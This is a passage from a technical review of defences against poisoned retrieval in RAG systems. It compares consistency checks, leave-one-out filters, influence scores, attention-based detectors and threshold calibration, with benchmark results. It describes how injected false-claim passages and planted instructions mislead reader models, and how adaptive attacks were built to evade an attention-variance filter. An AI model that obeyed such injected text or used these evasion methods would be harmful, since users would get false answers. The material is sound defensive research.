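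Wang and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and PopQA (often obscure people and works), with ten Google results for each question. They did not attack the search results, so the tests measure resistance to ordinary web search errors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers across all four sets.

| Reader | Closed-book | Ordinary RAG | Astute RAG |
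| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.3 |

Removing the source labels lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 58.6%. In a harsher test, Claude received five passages chosen to be unhelpful. Astute RAG nearly matched the closed-book reader, while ordinary RAG scored more than 50 points below it.

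TrustRAG's second stage adapts this method to defend against attacks, using the passages left after its clustering stage. Zhou and colleagues first ask the reader to write fewer than 50 words from its own knowledge, or "I don't know" if it is unsure. In a second call, the reader merges this text with the passages, under instructions to exclude any that are irrelevant, conflict with the most consistent information or simply dictate an answer. In a third call, the reader receives the merged text and the text it first wrote, with a warning that the external information may be untrustworthy, and gives the best answer it can. The three calls roughly double the running time. Neither system produces a consistency score, so an operator has no threshold to adjust.

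Zhou and colleagues used Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with Mistral Nemo, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o as readers. With one false-claim passage added per question, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 4–8% of the time with the full system, compared with 24–48% with no defense. They also removed the memory passage to measure its effect, but only with Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results of that test, also with one injected passage per question.

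| Question set | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy without memory | Accuracy with memory | Attack success without memory | Attack success with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 70% | 50% | 82% | 34% | 9% |
| MS MARCO | 75% | 54% | 83% | 35% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 51% | 66% | 32% | 18% |

Memory made a large difference on all three sets. It helped least on HotpotQA, where the reader knew the fewest answers.

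Closed-book scores depend on how the model is asked. When Zhou and colleagues added five injected passages per HotpotQA question, 98.6% of the retrieved passages were injected, and the first stage removed nearly all of them. The Llama reader then had to rely mostly on its memory, yet it answered 67% of questions correctly, compared with 38% in the closed-book test. Part of the gap may come from differences in the prompts, and part from HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions, where rejecting the attacker's answer leaves only the correct one.

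An attack can still succeed when many injected passages contradict the memory passage. In the same researchers' tests of Astute RAG on Natural Questions, raising the number of injected passages from one to five increased attack success from 10% to 46% with Mistral Nemo and from 6% to 24% with GPT-4o.

### The signal is weakest where retrieval matters most

Developers add retrieval because the model may lack the answer. *EcoSafeRAG* therefore argues that relying on the model's internal knowledge "conflicts with the design concept of RAG" and may introduce the model's biases. For this reason, its comparisons leave out TrustRAG's second stage and the keyword version of RobustRAG.

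Wang and colleagues' own results support the objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, and retrieval lowered that to 76.7%. On PopQA, it answered 29.8% correctly from memory, and retrieval raised that to 36%. The closed-book answer was a good reference only on the questions where the model hardly needed retrieved passages.

Conflicts between memory and retrieval are also common without any attack. In the same data, exactly one of the two answers was right for 19.2% of questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and retrieval in 52.6%, so always choosing the answer from memory would have been slightly less accurate than choosing at random. A detector that flagged every such conflict would have raised false alarms on about 10% of all questions, where the retrieved passages corrected the model's answer from memory. Astute RAG chose the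 right answer in about 80% of the conflicts, which shows that reading the passages provides information beyond the disagreement itself.

One reply is to weight the reader's memory by its confidence in that memory. In the witness model, the first reader's memory multiplies the odds of 1931 against 1947 by 0.8/0.01, or 80, which breaks the tie in case B but still leaves 1947 ahead in case C. The second reader's memory multiplies the odds by 1, so it does no harm. This answers the objection about unknown facts well if the reader's confidence is accurate and its memory is independent of the passages, but either condition may fail. A reader trained on the same web pages that the retriever returns may have learned a date from the same almanac that the passages copy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds the bias stated in its title, which could affect how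 a reader judges its own memory passage.

For many questions, the model has no remembered answer to compare with the documents. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) tested a small model on 1,386 questions with misleading documents. Without the documents, the model gave neither the correct nor the misleading answer to 1,131 of them (82%), and it answered only 175 correctly. An extreme case is RAMDocs, the benchmark from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025), which includes questions about different people or things that share a name. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on RAMDocs, answering from memory alone scored 5.8%. With Llama 3.3 70B, Astute RAG scored 31.8%, slightly below ordinary RAG at 32.6%, and TrustRAG scored 39.6%.

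Popular benchmarks probably overstate how well these methods work. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) argues that broad knowledge from training can cover the facts a benchmark requires, even if the benchmark never appeared in the training data. A reader model that can answer 70% of Natural Questions without retrieval has a much better reference for checking retrieved documents than one answering questions about a company's internal files.

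The reply is strongest for well-known facts. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a false sentence about each of 450 PopQA subjects, grouped by Wikipedia page views. In one test, the model answered from memory and then saw the sentence in the next turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer for 95% of the least-viewed subjects and 72% of the most-viewed ones. GPT-5.5 switched for 95% and 71%. Both models usually gave up their own answer even for famous subjects, so a separate closed-book comparison can catch conflicts that the final answer doesn't show.

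Asking the reader model to state how the context conflicts with its own answer sometimes helps. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash state the answer implied by the context, then its own answer, then the premise behind any difference, before giving a final answer. On 2,250 altered contexts, accuracy rose from 63.0% to 78.1%. With a simpler instruction to override context that conflicted with established facts, accuracy was 73.5%.

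Almost all of the gain came from swapped names and logical contradictions. For swapped names, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 88.0%. For temporal shifts, the category closest to changing 1931 to 1947, it rose only from 68.8% to 71.3%, which is within the margin of error. Memory cannot explain all of the 88%, since the closed-book reader answered only 43.7% of those questions correctly. The unaltered part of the text may have revealed the swaps. Gemini also generated the alterations, which may have made them easier for it to detect. The gains for three Claude models were between 2 and 5 points.

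### When the fact is newer than the model

Outdated memory is harder to handle than missing memory. A reader with no memory of a fact may at least report that it doesn't know, but a reader with an outdated memory may be confident in it. Suppose the question is which company operates the Harlan Bridge, and the contract changed hands last month. A reader trained before the change gives the old operator a probability of 0.8 and the new one 0.01. A true passage about the change then scores 4.61, an outdated passage scores 0.22, and an injected passage that names a false new operator may also score 4.61. Weighting the vote by confidence makes this worse because the reader's memory then favors the old operator over the new one by 80 to 1.

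A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its knowledge is out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) collected 3,511 dated questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and tested how well various signals identified facts that had changed since each model's training data ended. Measures of correctness, uncertainty and consistency had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56, about the same as guessing.

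A linear classifier that read the models' internal activations did much better, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.93. In a simulation that allowed outside checks on 20% of the answers, it found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty about the first token. An operator that hosts its own reader model could use such a classifier to ignore the model's memory on questions whose answers have probably changed. But the evidence so far covers only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and training data that ended by June 2024.

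A model may give an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open-weight models did this at rates from 4% to 10%, counting cases where other prompts could recover the newer fact. A single closed-book answer can therefore misrepresent what the model has learned.

Context also influences models least on changeable facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote talk, reports that whether a fact can change predicts a model's resistance to context better than the fact's popularity does. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two Qwen models both an old statement and its correction, and found that the models could still favor the old one. In that benchmark, the old statements often matched familiar world knowledge, while the corrections were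 invented. In such cases, treating agreement with the model's memory as evidence would favor the obsolete passage.

Sometimes the retrieved passage is out of date and the model is right. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. One genuine but outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct closed-book answers and 37% of Qwen's, even without an instruction to follow the document. Comparing documents with the model's memory would correctly flag these, but it would also flag a true update whenever the model's memory was out of date.

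For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and changed only the date of the question, which had a small effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. Recording expiry dates in the collection could therefore help resolve these conflicts, as long as attackers cannot write those dates.

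### Larger and newer readers

Larger models store more information, so their closed-book answers are a more useful reference for stable facts. Zhou and colleagues ran TrustRAG on Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. With one injected passage per MS MARCO question, attack success fell steadily with size, from 26% to 9%. On Natural Questions the trend was less regular, with rates of 8%, 13%, 9% and 5%.

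A model that can answer a question correctly on its own may still change its answer when given an outdated document. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly without retrieval, but an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Across the open models they tested, they found no systematic effect of size on how often this happened. Newer training data only moves the problem to later events. Most of the 12 models in their main test were significantly less accurate on recent medical reversals than on settled ones. On the recent set, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and Qwen 7B scored 61%.

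Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that instructions matter more than size. With no instruction about which source to trust, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a lone false sentence at least 97% of the time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they followed the false sentence 6–12% of the time. The open-weight models Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 still followed it 51% and 71% of the time.

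That instruction would have a serious drawback as a general defence, because a reader that ignored its passages would get many answers wrong. Closed-book accuracy on the 450 questions ranged from 40% for DeepSeek V3 to 62% for GPT-5.5. The test also used only false sentences, so it could not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a true correction.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes readers trained to suppress factual recall so that they rely on the evidence they are given. For such a reader, the closed-book distribution would be close to flat for almost every question, so a detector would need a different reference.

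## How the answer changes when a passage is removed

The remaining reference for a consistency check is the leave-one-out answer, which the reader gives when one retrieved passage is removed. A detector can compare it with the answer given with the full context to estimate how much the reader relied on that passage.

### Comparing distributions and comparing texts

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, define the influence of passage i as the KL divergence

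Σₐ p(a | q, R) × log( p(a | q, R) / p(a | q, R without i) ),

where q is the question and R is the full set of retrieved passages. Du and colleagues used the same formula for the closed-book comparison, but here the other passages are present on both sides.

Many operators cannot see these probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi could not either, so they regenerated the answer without the passage and measured how few words the two answers shared. They also measured changes in the citations but gave them less weight.

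Comparing only the answer texts takes less computation, but it can miss a large influence because the reader normally writes only its most probable answer. Suppose the reader gives 1931 a probability of 0.95 and 1947 a probability of 0.05 without the injected passage, and 0.55 and 0.45 with it. The reader answers "1931" both times, so comparing the texts gives zero. But the passage moved 40 percentage points of probability to the false year, a divergence of 0.69, and another passage like it could change the answer to 1947.

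If the reader always picks its most probable token, a change in the text proves that the distribution changed. If the top token has a probability of at least 1 − ε at every step up to the first difference, the divergence at that step is at least 2(½ − ε)². This minimum is 0.32 when 1 − ε is 90%, but only 0.0002 when it is 51%, so a reader whose top token is barely above 50% can answer with a different year after losing a passage that had little effect on its probabilities.

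Removing a benign passage can also change the answer. In a worked example from *ProvenAI*, removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer, while one cited document had only a weak influence. A detector therefore has to distinguish suspicious changes from ordinary ones.

### RAGuard's filter

*RAGuard* turns the comparison into a filter that runs before the user sees an answer:

1. The reader answers the question with all k passages.
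2. It answers k more times, each time without one of the passages.
3. An embedding model compares each leave-one-out answer with the full answer. Their cosine similarity sᵢ is the answer stability for passage i.
4. The system subtracts the entropy of the output without passage i from the entropy with all passages. This entropy differential, ΔHᵢ, is positive if removing the passage makes the reader more certain.
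5. Each passage gets the score Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ).
6. The system removes the passage with the highest score.

The filter needs k + 1 calls to the reader, or six when k is five. If it then removes one passage, no further call is needed, since the system already has the answer without that passage. On a local model, running the leave-one-out calls as a batch cuts the time to roughly that of two calls.

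A correct passage and an injected one can both strongly affect an answer. To distinguish them, *RAGuard* argues that only removing the injected one makes the answer more stable and less uncertain. But the stability term is just as large when the reader switches from a true answer to a false one as when it switches from false to true, so only the entropy term can distinguish these cases.

Tests of the filter used Natural Questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and five passages per question. Attack success fell to 0.000 in every completed test, whether or not the retriever had been trained to resist injected text.

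That result is much weaker than it looks, because attack success for the ordinary retriever was only 0.029 to 0.101 without the filter. An attack counted as successful only if the injected passage outranked the correct one and misled the reader. Under this definition, BM25, a keyword-matching retriever, scored 0.000 with no defence and up to 20% of the data poisoned.

The main tests also put at most one injected passage in each context, used a single random seed and did not include the passages from *PoisonedRAG*. Each setting had between 33 and 190 questions open to attack. Zero successes in 33 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, and zero in 190 with a rate of up to about 1.6%.

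The reported measures include the share of questions for which the correct passage stayed in the context, but not clean accuracy. With the specially trained retriever and 30% poisoning, the filter reduced this share from 0.318 to 0.274, so it deleted the correct passage from about one in seven of the contexts that had one. At 10% poisoning, the share fell by at most half a percentage point.

*RAGuard* does not report how much the entropy term contributes, because those runs were incomplete. In a related test, two classifiers used features that describe each passage's influence. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features, reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.377, while a neural classifier reached 0.732 (a perfect classifier scores 1). The filter's own score is close to a weighted sum, so it may leave much of the available information unused.

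### Three contexts, worked through

The table shows the score for case A, case B and a third context, in which one benign passage gives 1931 and the other four give no year. In cases A and B, a single injected passage is enough to mislead the reader. The similarity and entropy values are invented.

| Context | Passage removed | Answer before and after | 1 − s | Entropy before and after | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
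| Case A | Injected | 1947, 1931 | 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Case A | One that gives 1931 | 1947, 1947 | 0 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Case B | Either injected one | 1947, 1947 | 0 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0 |
| Case B | One that gives 1931 | 1947, 1947 | 0 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.05 |
| One benign source | The one that gives 1931 | 1931, "I don't know" | 0.70 | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One benign source | Any other | 1931, 1931 | 0 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0 |

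In case A, the filter removes the injected passage and the reader then answers correctly. The new answer gives a different year, but the stability term contributes only 0.10 because sentences that differ only in the year have similar embeddings. *RAGuard* lists such near-identical answers among its failure cases.

In case B, removing either injected passage leaves the other in place, and the answer stays at 1947. The reader becomes less certain of that answer, but the score doesn't count this drop. Removing a passage that correctly gives 1931 makes the reader more certain of 1947, so that passage gets the highest score. If the filter deletes it, the deletion helps the attacker.

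*RAGuard* calls coordinated passages its central known weakness and proposes repeating the procedure after each deletion. Removing one injected passage should reveal the influence of the other. But this works only if the first deletion removes an injected passage, which it does not in this example. *RAGuard* reports no results for the repeated version.

The single benign source gets a score of 0.70, twice that of the injected passage in case A, so no threshold can flag the injected passage without also flagging the benign one. Most contexts in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had a single useful passage.

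### Passages that hide one another's influence

Case B illustrates a general problem with removing passages one at a time. If two passages each suffice for an answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both appear to have no influence. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *TracLLM* with a tracing task. They added five injected passages per question to the collection, retrieved 50 passages, and used each method to select the five most responsible for the answer.

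| Method | Share of named passages that were injected |
| --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 24–34% |
| Reading each passage alone | 75–87% |
| Shapley values | 71–82% |

The ranges cover Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader. Reading each passage alone was also faster than leave-one-out, taking about two seconds instead of 19 to 33, because its prompts are much shorter.

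A Shapley value is the average change a passage makes when the system adds the passages in a random order. The misled reader in case B answers 1947 whenever its context includes at least one injected passage, so only the first injected passage added changes the answer. Each of the two comes first half the time, so each has a Shapley value of ½, while its leave-one-out influence is zero. In case C the values are ⅓ each. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also reports an example in which leave-one-out fails because of redundancy.

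Reading each passage alone has the opposite weakness. It found only 36% of injected passages when a false answer depended on two of them together, while Wang and colleagues' own method, which combines several kinds of score, found 91%.

Removing a passage can also have little effect on the answer when a legitimate document repeats the same fact elsewhere. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about long illustrated documents. The benchmark's makers had masked parts of a page, kept the part whose removal most affected the answer, and discarded ambiguous cases. This procedure retained 68% of the questions whose supporting fact appeared once, but only 37% of those whose fact had a copy.

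Shapley values would not be enough for a live detector, even if computing them were practical. They identify the passages that support an answer, whether the answer is true or false. Three benign passages that are each enough on their own to produce the answer 1931 would also get a value of ⅓ each.

### The Influence Score

Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami (2026), in *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs*, start from each passage alone. Their Influence Score uses semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to a question mean the same thing and high when their meanings are spread out. The score for passage i is

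entropy with all passages − entropy with passage i alone.

The researchers replaced one of five documents with an injected one and collected 1,000 wrong answers for each of three question sets. The injected document had the highest score in 86% of cases, was in the top two in 95%, and was always in the top three. Random ranking would put it first 20% of the time.

However, the baseline, which simply asked the model which document was responsible, was right in 73–87% of cases, depending on the reader and question set, compared with 77–92% for the Influence Score. One pair of published figures contains an error, since it gives GPT-4 a lower success rate for the top two documents (85%) than for the top one (87%).

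In the formula, entropy with all passages is the same for every passage in a context, so it cannot affect their order. The top-ranked passage is therefore the one that makes the reader most certain when read alone. In case A, a benign passage that plainly states 1931 could rank as high as the injected one or higher. The success rate is probably high because injected passages state their answer more directly than ordinary documents do.

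These tests included only successful attacks, each with one injected document. They support using the score to find the injected document after a successful attack, but not to detect whether an attack has occurred, because some passage ranks highest even in a context with no injected document.

### Does an injected passage make the reader less certain?

Ren and colleagues replaced two of five passages with injected ones and had Llama 3.1 8B answer each question ten times. Under attack, the model's perplexity was lower, which means it was more confident, and its ten answers were more alike. In contrast, *RAGuard* and Gerami and colleagues both reason that false information conflicts with the rest of the context and lowers the model's confidence.

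The two sides used different attacks, readers and measures. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) helps to separate the effects of these differences. It tested six open-weight models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The table shows averages over the models. The confidence gap is the average difference between how confident the model was and how often it was right. The AUC is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

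| Documents given | Accuracy | Confidence gap | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Correct only | 92% | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Correct, then wrong | 83% | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Wrong, then correct | 71% | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Wrong only | 43% | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Adding the wrong document to the correct one raised average entropy in all six models, whichever document came first. *RAGuard* makes this comparison in reverse, by removing a document, and the change is in the direction it assumes. When given only the wrong document, the models were confidently wrong, and their confidence predicted their errors no better than chance. The models and the measure were the same in both cases, so changing which documents are in the context is enough to produce both patterns.

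The choice of reader model cannot fully explain the difference either, because Llama 3.1 8B became more certain under Ren and colleagues' attack, but it and five other models became less certain when a wrong document was added to a correct one.

Averages can still mislead, because they include questions on which the wrong document did not change the answer. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered no with a confidence that rounds to 1.000 when the wrong document came first, and yes with a confidence of 0.997 when it was given only the correct document. Removing the wrong document therefore made the model slightly less certain, and *RAGuard*'s entropy term would have been zero even though the model had accepted the false claim.

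Two other studies fit this division between conflict and capture. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that entropy rose steadily as researchers added up to ten distracting passages. By contrast, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) replaced the supporting passages with misleading versions in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* Three models' uncertainty stayed low on questions where their answers went from mostly right to mostly wrong.

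A single attack can lower a model's confidence in some answers and still leave it highly confident in wrong ones. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) reports that injected text lowered models' confidence in answers that stayed correct, while many of the answers that flipped were highly confident. Raising the confidence threshold rejected more answers but did not reliably remove the errors. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), the share of answers that the model gave its top confidence rating fell from 95% to 75% after the attack, and the ratings no longer ranked correct answers above wrong ones (AUC 0.489).

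The measures also matter because they make different comparisons. Ren and colleagues compared attacked contexts with untouched ones, for questions that require several facts. The untouched contexts may have left the reader model unsure, in which case two passages that state an answer outright would raise its confidence. *RAGuard* compares a context with the same context minus one passage. If two passages were injected, as in Ren and colleagues' tests, removing one would leave the other in the context.

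*RAGuard* estimates entropy by normalising the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer and computing the entropy of the result. If normalising means scaling the probabilities to add up to one, five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each get the same entropy as five with 0.3 each. The entropy would then depend on the length of the answer and how evenly confidence is spread over it, rather than on how confident the reader is.

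The best-supported explanation is therefore that the effect depends on the attack. An injected passage tends to raise uncertainty when it competes with good evidence, and to lower it when it determines the answer or when little other evidence contradicts it. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same attacks and readers, which would settle the matter.

A confident false answer affects entropy-based scores differently. *RAGuard* ignores negative differentials, so the entropy term would add nothing to the injected passage's score but would not lower it either. If the entropy in case A were 0.10 with the injected passage and 0.30 without it, that passage's score would fall from 0.35 to 0.10. It might still rank first, but a threshold of 0.2 would now miss it. The Influence Score's ranking within a context would not change, but a threshold applied across contexts would become unreliable.

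Flagging unusually confident answers instead would also flag well-documented facts. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (2025) proposes that uncertainty should fall when a passage supports or corrects the model's answer. These requirements are sensible if the context is trustworthy, as the paper assumes. But a measure that met them would also show lower uncertainty when an injected passage changed the correct answer, 1931, to 1947.

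Han and colleagues trained a classifier to spot confident errors from the model's uncertainty and the embeddings of the question and documents. With only the wrong document present, it reached an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for confidence alone. But they trained it on that same condition, and an operator does not know in advance which condition applies. A version trained to recognise a large drop in confidence, relative to when only the correct document was present, scored 0.46.

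### Attention as a stand-in for influence

Removing passages one by one takes many calls to the reader, whereas the reader computes its attention weights anyway. D-SCAN, Ren and colleagues' detector, adds up the attention from the answer to each passage and divides it by the passage's length. It then converts the results into shares of the total and computes their entropy, which is low when a few passages receive most of the attention. A linear classifier combines this entropy with similar measures for individual tokens.

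With ten sampled answers per question, the classifier's AUC was 0.93 on 2Wiki, 0.83 on HotpotQA and 0.91 on MuSiQue, three sets of questions that require several facts. With one answer per question, which is closer to normal use, the AUCs were 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. D-SCAN also worked when the attack had failed to change the answer, a case that comparing answer texts would miss.

The training and test data both used injected passages in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, always two out of five passages, so the results do not show how the classifier would handle an unfamiliar attack. Ren and colleagues attribute most of the signal to differences between documents, but on HotpotQA, removing the token measures lowered the score more (to 0.75) than removing the document measures (to 0.80).

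Attention also spreads out when several passages support the same answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the attention that any one of m important tokens can receive. If the reader represents all m tokens identically, the limit is 1/m. In their tests on HotpotQA, the highest attention weight on injected text fell steadily as they added more injected passages while keeping the context the same length.

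The next table uses invented attention shares to show the effect on two measures of concentration, entropy and variance. With equal shares, the entropy would be 1.61 and the variance would be zero.

| Context | Attention shares (%) | Entropy | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A, misled reader | Injected 60; others 10 each | 1.23 | 400 |
| Case B, misled reader | Injected 35 each; others 10 each | 1.43 | 150 |
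| Case C | Injected 27 each; others 10 each | 1.52 | 67 |
| One benign source | Source 60; others 10 each | 1.23 | 400 |

The benign source looks exactly like the injected passage in case A. Attention shows which passage the reader took its answer from, and a reader with one good source should rely on that source.

*AttnTrace* reduces the spreading of attention by averaging measurements over many random subsets of the context. If the system draws three of the five passages in case B, there is a 60% chance that it draws exactly one of the two injected ones, so attention is not split between them. On HotpotQA, *AttnTrace* traced malicious texts with a precision and recall of 0.95 in about ten seconds, while *TracLLM* scored 0.80 on both and took more than 100 seconds.

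### Can an effective attack be hard to notice?

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Through the Stealth Lens* that influence must be concentrated in any attack where a few injected passages override many benign ones, not just in current attacks. Each injected passage must have an unusually large effect on the answer, and that effect should be detectable.

An attack's stealth can be defined with a game. An arbiter picks a question and retrieves a benign set of passages. The attacker may inject passages up to a fixed fraction of the set, and the arbiter shows the defender the original and altered sets in random order. The defender must identify which set contains injected text. Its advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and ½, so an attack is perfectly stealthy if no efficient defender can do better than chance.

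Choudhary and colleagues propose a defender that picks the set whose attention shares have the larger variance. Among attacks that had misled the undefended reader, it won 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28 over chance. A real detector has a harder task because it is given only one context, with no clean copy for comparison.

The argument holds only if injected passages are a minority and the benign passages agree on the correct answer, with at least two supporting it. It therefore does not cover a context with only one benign source. Even when these conditions hold, a trace may be impractical to find. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide it from every detector that runs in a reasonable time, and they do not claim that attention measures causal influence.

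Their attention-variance filter works on a single context:

1. For each passage, add up the attention from the answer to the passage's most-attended tokens. Versions of the filter use the top five, the top ten or all of them.
2. Convert the totals to percentages of the attention paid to all passages.
3. If the variance of the percentages exceeds 26.2, remove the passage with the highest one.
4. Repeat with the remaining passages until the variance is low enough or the filter has removed the largest number of injected passages it allows for.

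The threshold is the average variance in clean contexts plus one standard deviation, measured with one reader model on one question set. If nine of ten passages receive equal shares of attention, the variance exceeds the threshold when the tenth receives more than about 25% of the total.

The main tests placed one injected passage among ten for every question. Without the filter, planted instructions misled Llama 2 on 88% of RealtimeQA questions. The filter reduced that to 2–5%, depending on how many tokens it counted. For false claims on Natural Questions, attack success was only 5–11% across the five readers before filtering, and the version that counts all tokens lowered it to 2–5%. Clean accuracy fell by four to six points on average.

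The filter did much worse with a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Planted instructions on Natural Questions still succeeded 19–29% of the time, compared with 33% without a defence. GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers computed attention with Mistral 7B instead. The filter still cut the success rate of planted instructions on the same questions from 33% to 3–11%.

Choudhary and colleagues also built attacks to get past their own filter and tried them on 20 questions per set. The attacks succeeded at most 35% of the time, which was still less often than without the filter. Attacking each question took up to 10,000 seconds of computation, nearly three hours, and the attacker needed full access to the model and the exact benign passages.

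## Turning a score into a decision

A system needs a threshold to turn a consistency score into a decision. The attention filter of Choudhary and colleagues, for example, acts when the variance exceeds 26.2. Changing that threshold would not affect the ranking of contexts, but it would change how many benign passages the filter deletes and how many injected ones it misses. Many studies report only one side of this trade-off. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against injected passages and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold they used.

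### Five rules for acting on a score

| Rule | What it needs | What it guarantees about false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cut-off | A number chosen in advance | Nothing |
| Always remove the top-scoring passage or group | Nothing | Nothing |
| Quantile of benign scores | A calibration set, meaning retrievals believed to be free of attack | Roughly the chosen rate, if the set is large and new benign questions resemble it |
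| Conformal p-value | A calibration set | At most the chosen rate on average, for a set of any size, if new benign questions resemble it |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples of attacked and benign retrievals | Nothing by itself |

None of these rules guarantees that the detector will catch an attack.

A fixed cut-off works only if a given score means the same thing in every system. *Trustworthy RAG* combines its signals into a trust score between 0 and 1 and flags anything below 0.5. With Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, 91% of the verdicts were correct. With Qwen 3.5 35B, 71% were correct, compared with the 85% that would have been correct if nothing had been flagged. Qwen's hedged answers matched the passages less closely, which pushed 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples below 0.5. When the researchers instead set each reader's threshold at the 10th percentile of its scores on clean samples,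 the thresholds were 0.71 for Llama, 0.58 for Mistral 7B and 0.43 for Qwen.

Cut-offs also depend on the retriever and the collection. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) tested a limit on the length of a passage's embedding and had to set it at 1.7 for one retriever and 13 for another. When Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's clustering stage on four collections without changing its thresholds, it flagged 1.4% of the benign passages in the medical collection and 66.5% in the financial one. In one set of tests by Zhang and colleagues, it flagged 66% to 100% of benign passages, depending on the attack.

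Always removing the top-scoring item requires no threshold, but almost every context has a top-scoring item, even when nothing was injected. CoordGuard's aggressive setting, which always deletes the top-scoring group, deleted a group for about 90% of benign questions.

With a quantile rule, the operator scores a set of benign retrievals and acts only on scores above a chosen percentile of that set, such as the 95th. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents this as a hypothesis test for its perplexity filter, which is also called RAGuard but is unrelated to the leave-one-out filter. The null hypothesis is that a passage is benign, and the filter rejects that hypothesis if the passage's score falls in the most extreme fraction α of benign scores. Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt the filter with a nominal false positive rate of 10% and measured 9.8%.

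A filter's measured false-positive rate can also be far from its target. In the same study, DRS, which checks for embeddings displaced in directions where clean ones barely vary, had a target of 1% but flagged 10.3% of benign passages. A difference between calibration and testing may explain part of the gap, since the threshold came from the top 50 passages for 20 calibration questions, while the tests used the top ten for other questions.

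These rates are per passage. The share of unattacked questions that lose at least one passage is higher, about 41% when the rate is 10% and each question has five passages.

A classifier trained on labelled attacks can be very accurate on attacks like those in its training data. In 2024, *RevPRAG* used the reader's internal activations to catch 97% to 99% of attacks made with the *PoisonedRAG* method. But a classifier can use any difference between injected and clean passages, including accidents of how researchers built the data. In the data for D-SCAN, the attention-based classifier, Kumar and Sahaym found that injected passages had about 119 to 162 words while clean ones had 100, so word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999.

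Their own classifier had learned to treat short medical passages as suspicious. When the injected passages had ordinary lengths, its AUC was still 0.953, but it missed 98.6% of them at its original threshold. With a threshold that flagged 5% of benign passages, it would have missed 32% of the injected ones. They call this calibration collapse. A new threshold can partly repair it. When they also removed a second telltale feature, the AUC fell to about 0.5, so no threshold could help.

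### The conformal rule

A conformal p-value is a quantile rule with a small correction that makes its guarantee exact. Suppose the operator has n benign calibration scores and a new question arrives. If the new question is also benign and comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The p-value is its place from the top divided by the number of places:

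p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

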